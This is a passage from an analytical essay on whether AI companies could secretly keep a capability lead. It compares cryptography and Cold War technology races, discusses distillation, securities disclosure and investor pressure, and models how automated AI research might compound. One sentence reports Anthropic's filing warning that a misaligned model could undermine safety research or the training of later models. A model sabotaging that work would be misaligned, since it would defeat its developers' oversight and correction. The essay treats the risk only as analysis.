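The key cancels out of the difference between two messages, so the attacker can follow that difference without knowing the key. DES then scrambles the data using lookup tables. If a table turns one input difference into the same output difference unusually often, the attacker can trace a likely path through the cipher and deduce parts of the key. In one DES table, for example, 8 of the 32 pairs with a certain input difference produce the same output difference, while an even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give 2. IBM made 8 the maximum and arranged the tables so that a path had to go through many of them. An attacker therefore needs about 160 trillion chosen messages.

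Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the technique in 1988. Shamir showed an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir published several papers soon afterwards. Outsiders had started to rediscover the secret after about 14 years and published it after 16.

Differential cryptanalysis probably took so much longer to rediscover than public-key cryptography because IBM had strengthened DES against it. Someone who tried an early form of the attack on the full cipher would have made little progress. Lack of interest doesn't explain the delay, since many people looked for shortcuts for breaking DES, and some suspected IBM of hiding a weakness in it. Outsiders also reverse-engineered several of the design rules, but the rules didn't reveal the attack they guarded against. The early open results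 came from work on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT that was easier to attack this way. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas on a four-round version of FEAL in 1988, and Murphy used the full method on a newer one.

Public-key cryptography was also probably easier to discover than differential cryptanalysis. Once someone asked whether two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret, finding a method took only fairly elementary number theory. Cocks joined GCHQ straight from university in 1973 and had a working method by November. Discovering differential cryptanalysis took close experience of designing and breaking ciphers, which few people outside government had. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, almost nobody published research papers on cryptography in the early 1970s.

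With only two cases, luck could explain much of the difference. But a secret AI training method might resemble either case. Competitors could quickly find a simple idea, such as rewarding a model for correct answers, because it addresses a problem they all have. A fix for a fault that appears only in the largest training runs might stay secret longer, because a competitor who has never attempted such a run would not know about the fault.

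### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and that longer reasoning improved the results. But it did not publish the training recipe and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reached several of the same benchmark scores. DeepSeek also released a paper on how reinforcement learning had taught R1 to reason.

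By this count, DeepSeek took roughly a ninth of the time between Cocks's note and RSA. But the comparison makes DeepSeek look faster than it was, because it counts from when Cocks wrote his idea down but from when OpenAI released a product. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which many people consider a forerunner of o1. Counting from that report, DeepSeek took about 14 months.

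OpenAI has not published its method, so it may also differ from DeepSeek's more than the scores suggest. And DeepSeek benefited from the release of o1-preview, which showed that the approach worked and roughly how to do it, and gave competitors a score to aim for.

### How far behind open models are

R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Researchers often use the best open-weight models to measure how quickly others catch up with the leading closed models, which customers can use only through the developer.

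Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Because the lag depends on when it is measured, Epoch AI's estimate of four months in May and Raschka's of three in December don't show that open models are catching up. The two estimates also used different indexes, and Epoch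 AI's was an average over five months.

Open models' lag looks longer on tests that developers cannot practise for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind. All of these lags are much shorter than the gaps in cryptography.

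### Distillation

Competitors may close these gaps partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers (and its reasoning, if visible), discards the bad ones and trains its own model to imitate the rest. This copies some of the stronger model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them.

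In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, using resellers and proxies to get around geographic restrictions. They also said that DeepSeek had used the results to train R1 and its base model, V3, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

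Billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek said it used to train V3, but a small amount can be enough to teach a specific skill. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples, prepared with the help of R1, to teach smaller models to reason.

The agencies object to the scale of the distillation, to the breaches of the American companies' terms of use and to the copying of abilities that those companies restrict. They call distillation itself a legitimate and useful research technique. DeepSeek and Moonshot dispute how much distillation contributed to their models.

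DeepSeek's researchers told referees of their 2025 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the commentator She Zongming (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributed the gains in its Kimi K3 model to its own architecture. She Zongming adds that American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation before Moonshot announced K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, in October, and that the model improved anyway. This suggests that Chinese progress would not stop without free access to American models. It does not prove that K3.1 Pro owed nothing to distillation, because Moonshot could have used outputs it had collected earlier or got past the new defences.

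### Catching up with a model nobody can use

A company could keep a secret lead for longer than the few months these lags suggest, because all of them are measured from the date a closed model becomes public. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and an open-weight model matches it in October. The measured lag is three months, but the company was ahead for nine. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may be too low partly because leading companies do not always release their best models.

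An unreleased model also gives competitors no outputs to learn from, so they might need longer to match it. Suppose a competitor has a constant chance of catching up each month, partly from studying the leader's product and partly from its own research and from recruiting the leader's staff. If the average wait is four months while the product is public, then without it

average wait = 4 months ÷ share of the chance that does not depend on the product

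Hiding the product lengthens the wait to only about four and a half months if nine tenths of the chance comes from the competitor's own research and recruits, to eight months if half does, and to 20 months if a fifth does. Nobody has measured this share. It is probably small if distillation matters as much as the US agencies say, but it could be large if Moonshot is right.

Hiding a model also conceals that such a model is possible, and Ellis's experience suggests that this matters. GCHQ had no incentive to look for public-key cryptography while everyone thought it was impossible. The Bell report changed that, even though it didn't contain the solution. A company that advertises what its unreleased model can do similarly encourages competitors, even if they never see an output they could train on.

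For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twelve mentioned preserving a competitive advantage as a motive, and six mentioned stopping capabilities from spreading. One predicted that a company would keep its strongest model private and distil it into cheaper models for customers. Competitors could then learn from the cheaper models, but only what the company had chosen to put into them. The sample was small and partly self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

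The GCHQ case shows that outsiders can rediscover an idea even without a product to study, although it took at least three years. AI researchers would probably be faster because there are many more of them than there were academic cryptographers in the 1970s, they work on the same problems with similar chips, and some change employers and bring what they know.

A secret speedup may depend on many separate improvements. If the leading company has ten secret methods, and a competitor has an independent 50% chance of finding each one within a year, the competitor will find five on average but has only about a 0.1% chance of finding all ten. The competitor may still catch up in performance while most of the leader's methods are secret, because it may find other improvements that the leader has missed.

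## Public money, private investors and the pressure to release

A company that keeps its best model to itself gives competitors less to copy, but gives up the money customers would have paid to use the model. The secret programs of the twentieth century had no customers, so secrecy didn't reduce their income. Taxpayers funded them, mostly without knowing it.

### Two billion dollars in the Army's accounts

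When General Groves took charge of the bomb project in September 1942, officials expected it to cost less than $100 million in total. Groves had been helping to run all Army construction, and he recalled in his memoir that the sum was less than he and his colleagues spent in a normal week (quoted in Isegoria, *It was much less than our total over-all spending*, 2025). The plan President Roosevelt approved that December itemised $500 million, and the final cost exceeded $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive.

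The project's leaders gave it to the Army partly because they thought the Army could best enforce wartime secrecy, as the National Counterintelligence Center explains. The Army also had enormous accounts where the costs could go. The United States spent about $80 billion on its military in 1945 alone, so even $2 billion spread over several years did not stand out.

In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, the under secretary, wrote that the War Department paid for the project with funds that Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers and with a fund he supervised called "Expediting Production". When that fund ran short in February 1945, he asked a House subcommittee for permission to add other War Department money to it. In a closed session, officials said that the project was extremely secret, that the President had ordered it and that it was vital to winning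 the war. They admitted spending $1.2 billion and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee raised no objection. Patterson told another group of congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project.

A few legislators knew more, because Secretary of War Henry Stimson had spoken to the Speaker of the House and other leaders about a year earlier. Congress authorised $800 million for the bomb in 1944 through an innocuous clause that only eight legislators understood, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson. Groves said after the war that congressional leaders had hidden the money in spending bills and told colleagues that it could not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Some members resented this, and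 by early 1945 one was threatening an investigation.

The CIA had an even easier way to pay for the U-2. A 1949 law let its director spend money on confidential matters by signing a certificate, without the usual receipts and approvals that let government auditors trace a payment. In March 1955 the agency signed a $22.5 million contract with Lockheed for the first 20 aircraft. It had already mailed a first cheque for more than $1 million to the home of Lockheed's chief designer so that work could continue during the negotiations. The Air Force supplied the engines from its own orders.

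In both programs, taxpayers could not refuse to pay, their representatives asked few questions and nobody needed a product to sell. Officials still expected an eventual result. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the government's war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the bomb failed after so much spending. But the programs had to deliver only once, at the end, and the estimated cost could rise twentyfold before then without the public hearing about it. An AI company that wanted twenty times its planned budget would have to persuade investors to provide it.

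### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company first sells stock to the public. In it, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, but points out that the company did not define a contribution. The 45-fold rise in code was far larger than the doubling in the pace of progress that METR estimated ten days after the filing.

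Anthropic did not hide its plans for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the company's core business plan, and reports that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the S-1 filing cover risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warned in the filing that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work or the training of later models. Willison (2026) noticed that a later video for prospective investors gave new details of how the company trains and serves Claude on four families of chips.

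Anthropic evidently disclosed some information because it needed money, but it had already published its automation figures voluntarily in September. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, quotes the company's argument that the public should know nearly as much as the leading labs do, and its request that other developers publish similar numbers. The filing therefore shows what one fairly open company chose to tell investors, and a company that preferred secrecy would have tried to disclose only what the law required.

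### What securities law requires

The legal minimum for disclosure depends on what is "material". American courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company selling shares to the public must publish a document describing its business, its finances and its main risks, including known trends likely to affect its results. Investors can sue if the document misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled.

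No rule specifically requires a company to disclose how much of its code AI writes or how quickly its models are improving. A company that volunteers such a number must not present it misleadingly, but it can often say nothing. American law imposes no general duty to publish every material fact as soon as it arises. It also lets a company describe its technology in broad terms and protect its training methods as trade secrets. When a company must attach an important contract to its filing, it can usually black out details that are not material and that it treats as confidential.

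The disclosure rules are much better at exposing money. Before the filing, *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment platform Augment, listed what only the prospectus would reveal, including the cost of serving customers, how much of that cost was computing power, and how heavily the company relied on a few large customers. If a listed company secretly moved a large part of its computing power from customers to research, its revenue would probably grow more slowly and its research costs would rise. Both changes would appear in its accounts, but an analyst might attribute them to strong competition and an expensive training run.

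The accounts also arrive late. American public companies normally report each quarter's results within about six weeks of its end, so a change made on the first day of a quarter might not appear in the accounts for four and a half months. Anthropic's first filing lacked full results for the quarter that had ended 26 days earlier. Some people accused the company of hiding them, but Mowshowitz thought it could not have prepared them to the required standard in time.

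A company can keep an entire prospectus private for a while. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The public saw a version 147 days later. The regulator's staff can ask for changes but do not certify a company's claims. The prospectus states that the commission has not ruled on its accuracy and that saying otherwise is a crime.

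### What AI researchers expected

Field and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees whether companies would publicly deploy models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the models internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on circumstances, and three of them said it would vary by company. The table gives the number of interviews in which each reason came up.

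| Reason to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Customers' specialised uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets would spread anyway | 3 |

Several researchers thought the government would force companies to give outsiders access, and one expected the FBI to raid a company that refused. Another argument was that AI companies know little about most other industries, so they can make more money by selling AI for specialised uses to people who do. Interviewees also pointed to company culture, contrasting Meta's tradition of openness with OpenAI's more closed approach.

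Ten interviewees mentioned financial pressure, but only four people clearly expected public release, so at least six of the ten did not clearly expect the pressure to lead to release. One of the four, a startup founder, said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue.

No company had as much money at the time of the interviews as Anthropic has now. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion. In the third quarter it earned $16.8 billion. Sacra, which publishes research on companies, reports that this was 1.72 times what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure, which implies spending of about $9.8 billion. Anthropic's cash could have covered spending at that rate for more than three years with no income, so it could afford to withhold a model for a year. But it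 has also committed to about $800 billion of future computing, roughly six times its cash, and will need customers or new investors to pay for it.

### When withholding a model pays

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the pressure to release will weaken. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that as research speeds up, the leading company loses more and gains less by releasing its models.

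Releasing a model takes a lot of tedious work. A company has to build filters against misuse, design interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want, such as designing slides, which do little for AI research. The faster research is moving, the more progress a company gives up by spending a month on this work. Patel adds that if each new model threatens more office jobs, companies may fear that releases will provoke the government, whereas working in private will not. He acknowledges that AI has not yet automated such jobs from end to end.

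The benefit falls because a company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its present models. As evidence of such priorities, Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, in a passage that *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) also quotes. The fund estimated that Anthropic's own staff and systems accounted for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. It also estimated that more than 70% of the company's computing power went to training, experiments and this internal use. Patel would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days.

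A simple inequality shows what has to change for Patel to be right. Let V be the value of the research that a company can do with the computing power it saves by withholding a model. Let R be the revenue it loses, and K what it loses because investors provide less money or demand better terms. Withholding pays if

V > R + K

Suppose, with invented numbers, that serving a new model for six months would take $1 billion worth of computing power. The model would bring in $5 billion more than the company could earn by selling only its old one, so R is $5 billion. Disappointed investors would cost the company another $2 billion at its next sale of shares, so K is $2 billion. Withholding the model is worthwhile only if each dollar of computing power produces research worth more than $7. The company should therefore release the model if AI systems are mediocre researchers and a dollar produces $4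 worth of research, but withhold it if they improve and a dollar produces $10 worth.

The company can also sell a weaker version, as several of Field's interviewees expected. Suppose this version earns $4 billion of the $5 billion and needs only a fifth of the computing power. R falls to $1 billion, and K might fall to $0.5 billion because revenue is still growing. The company can put the other $800 million worth of computing power into research. Even if each dollar of that computing power produces only $4 of value, the total is $3.2 billion, more than twice the $1.5 billion the company loses. A good substitute for its best model can therefore make secrecy profitable well before AI systems become excellent researchers.

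Computing power is scarce, so whatever Anthropic uses to serve customers is unavailable for research. In spring 2026 the company made many customers use up their five-hour limits faster on weekday mornings, California time, according to a notice quoted in *AI #162*. Its accounts allow a very rough estimate of what customers pay for computing power. If 30% of the spending that Sacra reports went on serving customers, as the leaked letter implies, each dollar spent serving them brought in about $5.70 (1.72 ÷ 0.3). One of Field's interviewees guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, or $10 for each dollar spent. On those figures, Anthropic would do better to shift some computing power from customers to research.

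That conclusion is fragile, because both of its main inputs are estimates that nobody outside the company can check. The $5.70 is an average, and the next dollar of computing power might earn more or less. A salary measures what the research would cost if people did it, which may be far from what the research is worth to the company. A company can also move computing power a little at a time, rather than all at once, until another dollar of it is worth the same in either use. If Patel is right, outsiders should expect a gradually widening gap between public and internal models, which is harder to notice than a sudden end to releases.

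Competition limits the gap. If a rival releases a better model, customers leave and R rises sharply. The leader then has to release something at least as good, but it can withhold anything better. A company well ahead of its rivals could therefore appear from its products to be just keeping up. A company that withheld its best models for safety, as some of the employees who spoke to Mills wanted, would release much the same products.

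### Investors who did not ask for a product

Investors don't always insist that AI companies release products, at least when they trust the founder. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, announced that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion.

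But $3 billion would have covered Anthropic's computing and infrastructure for only about four weeks of its third quarter. *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* puts the cost of a secret intelligence explosion at $10 billion to $100 billion, within a much wider range of plausible figures. It notes that private investors have financed projects that large, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia. But those investors knew what they were paying for and could estimate the price of gas. Nobody seems to have raised tens of billions of dollars for AI while keeping the work hidden from the start.

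A company could avoid this problem by building in public, selling its models and attracting investors for several years, then withholding its best work once it had raised enough money. Anthropic's $131 billion already exceeds the top of that $10 billion to $100 billion range. Its new shareholders could not easily object, because they could not outvote the founders. A company controlled by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board. Shareholders who disliked the secrecy could sell, which would lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise more money.

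A private company can show its unreleased models to a few large investors under confidentiality agreements and keep their money without telling anyone else. However, each investor becomes another possible source of a leak. The letter that the fund Situational Awareness wrote for its own investors shows how such information gets out.

A lab inside a rich company needs outside investors even less. Several of Field's interviewees thought that such labs had more freedom to keep their models internal. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its profits from advertising and does not report the lab's finances separately. Alphabet has reported the cost of general AI research in a category called "Alphabet-level activities", along with various corporate expenses. This is the nearest private equivalent to the Army appropriations of 1944, because readers of the accounts can see the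 total but not how much of it pays for a particular project. Alphabet's shareholders still expect good products, but the company can satisfy them with its search engine while the lab keeps its best model internal.

Investors can also obscure the rate of progress by rewarding exaggeration. The more sceptical interviewees told Field and colleagues that this gives labs an incentive to overpromise. Suppose that 90% of companies whose research is speeding up tell investors so, and that 60% of the others make the same claim. The claim is then only 1.5 times as likely to come from a company that is speeding up as from one that isn't. An investor who saw a 20% chance that a company was speeding up should raise that estimate to only about 27% after hearing the claim. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its rate of progress had doubled and leave most of its audience unconvinced.

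Securities law makes some claims more credible than others. A US statute protects many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits, but not those in an initial public offering, so executives have reason to be more careful in a prospectus than in an interview. Even careful claims can be unclear, however. A week after Anthropic's filing, Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) mentioned both the share of code that Claude writes and the company's "imminent" acceleration in its headline, and readers could easily have taken the share of code as a measure of the acceleration.

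## Whether compounding progress preserves a secret lead

A company that can afford to withhold its best models may still lose its lead to a rival. Most of the famous technological leads of the twentieth century lasted a few years at most. But if AI progress compounds, a company that starts a few months ahead might pull further away. Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that for this reason a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", as quoted by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

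### Leads in earlier technology races

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tabulates when countries first had several strategically important technologies. The table here gives more exact dates for five of those technologies and adds stealth aircraft.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
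| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |
| Stealth aircraft of its own in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | about 34 years |

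Some of these gaps depend on what counts as catching up. In August 1953, nine months after the United States tested its first hydrogen device, the Soviets tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. An American reached space three weeks after Yuri Gagarin, but no American orbited the Earth until ten months after him.

The leads shrank for different reasons. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its fission bomb, and Hiroshima had shown everyone that such a bomb would work. Soviet physicists began studying the hydrogen bomb in the 1940s, well before the first American test, so the two countries were working partly in parallel. The space races were even closer because both countries were already building large rockets for their missiles.

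The US kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades even though the underlying idea was public. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how edges scatter radio waves. The US Air Force had it translated, and Lockheed's engineers used it to calculate how an aircraft would look on radar. The Soviet Union had the theory first but gave stealth a lower priority, and its collapse in 1991 left Russia with little money for new aircraft. Rival AI companies have similar chips and a strong interest in the same methods, so their competition is more like the missile race.

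Bostrom argued that the outcome of a race to superintelligence would depend on how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, compared with the gap between competitors. If the leader needs only weeks, it will finish before a rival six months behind has started. Many projects will go through the transition at the same time if it takes decades. On this argument, a lead of a few months can become decisive without growing longer, provided the leader makes enough progress in those months.

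### Time ahead and capability ahead

An AI company's lead can be measured in time or in capability. Its calendar lead, L, is how long ago it reached the level that the follower has now reached. Its capability lead is how much better its systems are than the follower's at a given moment. The same calendar lead gives a larger capability lead when progress is faster, just as two cars that pass a road sign four minutes apart are two miles apart if both travel at 30 miles an hour and four miles apart if both travel at 60.

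A convenient unit for capability is a month of progress at the pace that was normal before AI sped up the research. If v is the leader's speed, in months of old-pace progress per month, the capability lead at time t is all the progress the leader has made in the last L months:

capability lead = ∫ v(s) ds, from s = t − L to s = t

With a calendar lead of four months, the capability lead is 4 months of old-pace progress if v has stayed at 1, and 8 if v has stayed at 2. If v doubles every six months and has now reached 8, the integral is

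8 × (6 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−4/6)) ≈ 26

The follower is still four months behind, but that lead now equals more than two years of progress at the old rate. Patel makes the same point about a company's own products. As progress speeds up, a constant delay before each release means a larger difference in ability between the company's internal and released models.

*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) gives a rough measurement of such a gap at Anthropic. It uses the chart in METR's assessment to compare the company's best internal and public models on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index, or 5.4 points after allowing for the time when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable.

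The points can be converted into time. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on LessWrong, Anthropic's models gained 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 28.8 points a year from then on. Five points can be described as either about four months of progress at the old pace or about two months at the new one. The new pace is about 1.9 times the old one, and METR also estimated that the pace had nearly doubled.

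Converting points into months depends on which line one draws through the chart. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thought a sudden jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data quite well. At that rate, five points would take nearly two and a half months.

An average can also hide a much longer delay for one model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, reports that Anthropic had been using the first version of Mythos internally since 24 February and had not released it publicly four months later. Anthropic had released other models in the meantime, which kept the average gap down.

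Brinton's figure compares Anthropic with its own customers, not with its competitors. OpenAI may have internal models just as good, in which case Anthropic would have no lead over it. Developers of open-weight models were about three or four months behind the best public models in 2026, and presumably further behind the private ones.

### How fast a calendar lead changes

A follower closes a calendar lead by getting through each stage faster than the leader did. Over a short period, the follower makes a certain amount of progress. If the leader once took longer to make the same progress, the follower has gained time on it. So the calendar lead changes at the rate

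dL/dt = 1 − (follower's speed now ÷ leader's speed when it was at the same level)

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended even though the Soviets were falling further behind in time. Roosevelt approved the full American plan in December 1942, and the first test followed 31 months later. The Soviets greatly enlarged their own program in August 1945, about 32 months after Roosevelt's decision, and tested a bomb 48 months after that. If the two expansions count as the same stage, the Soviets then moved at 31 ÷ 48, or about 65%, of the American speed, despite having a stolen design. By the formula, their delay should have grown by 0.35 months each month, or about 17 months in all, and it did grow from 32 months to 49.

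A follower in AI might do better. If it moves 25% faster than the leader did at each level, the ratio is 1.25 and the calendar lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month. A four-month lead disappears in 16 months. The capability lead, however, may grow for much of that time, as it does in this example, where the leader's speed starts at 1 and doubles every six months:

| Months from now | Leader's speed | Calendar lead (months) | Capability lead (old-pace months) |
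|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |

The capability lead starts at 3.2 because the leader was progressing more slowly during the four months before the start. Over the next eight months, the calendar lead halves while the capability lead grows by 40%, because the follower is progressing faster than the leader did at the same level but still more slowly than the leader is now. The capability lead begins to shrink after about eight months, when the follower becomes faster than the leader.

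Someone who tracked only the delay between the two companies would conclude after eight months that the race was getting closer. They would correctly predict who eventually catches up but misjudge who has the greater advantage at the time. A company that hides its speed makes this mistake more likely, because outsiders need to know its speed to work out the difference in ability from the delay.

### Whether automated research would keep speeding up

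The examples above assume that the leader's speed keeps doubling. Whether it would keep doubling depends partly on the returns to research effort, or r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines r so that doubling research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2ʳ.

Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. If r is 1, doubling the research effort doubles efficiency, which is just enough to keep progress at the same rate. If r is above 1, each improvement enlarges the workforce by more than the next one requires, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, the workforce grows more slowly than the difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress slows.

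Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared how quickly software in each field improved with how quickly the number of published papers grew, using papers as a stand-in for researchers. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest estimate is for language models, with a 90% interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields start at about 0.4 and 0.7, so they include values at which progress would fade.

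Chan and colleagues used these estimates to work out how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. Their model is

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. With full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ ÷ β is greater than 1.

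Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. At these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent improvements in how efficiently developers train models. A has to double about 8.5 times for progress to become ten times as fast. They calculate that nine doublings take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

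In the same model, if a rival reaches each stage four months after the leader, the calendar lead stays at four months. But by the time the leader is moving ten times as fast, the capability lead will have grown to about 21 months of progress at the old pace. If r is below 1, a four-month lead represents less and less progress over time. With β still at 1.01 and r at 0.73, for example, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last.

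Even then, automation might cause a large burst of progress at first. Whatever the value of r, a company that suddenly gained the equivalent of a million researchers would probably speed up before harder problems slowed it down. A secret lead could become large for a few months and then fade.

The model cannot hold for long. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months, so the model predicts infinite progress two months after the pace reaches ten times its original level. Chan and colleagues accept that the model breaks down at this extreme. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments. Economists developed such models for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, not by a factor of a hundred.

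The estimates of r are also weak at ordinary speeds. A count of papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision and now help train almost every large language model. Computing power also grew rapidly in the same years. If some apparent software improvements worked only because companies had more chips, r would be lower when the supply of chips is fixed. On the other hand, most estimates leave out gains made after the first stage of training, and including them would raise r. A few exceptionally able AI researchers might also be worth more than many mediocre ones.

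### Experiments, human tasks and training time

Ho and Whitfill show how much a shortage of computing power for experiments could matter. They estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research input, based on its share of research spending. If better software multiplies only the labour, the effective value of r falls to a third of the original estimate, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, and progress fades in all three fields.

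That calculation assumes a fixed relationship between labour and computing power, in which companies can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily companies can do so. They used 27 annual observations of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) to see how each changed its mix of the two as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if extra labour can readily replace computing power and below 1 if each is of limited use without more of the other.

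The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, researchers with few chips could manage by designing better experiments, and an intelligence explosion would be possible. The second model assumed that experiments have to grow with the largest AI models, so a test that was informative in 2020 would be too small in 2024. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

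The second result may depend heavily on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They took this ratio from a report on OpenAI's computing use in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which is what the second model is supposed to study. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, because nobody knows how well small experiments will predict the behaviour of much larger models.

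A shortage of computing power would not necessarily keep a lead small. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which neither labour nor computing power can fully replace the other. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Progress could not accelerate forever, but if a company merely tripled its pace, a tenth of that limit, a four-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old pace.

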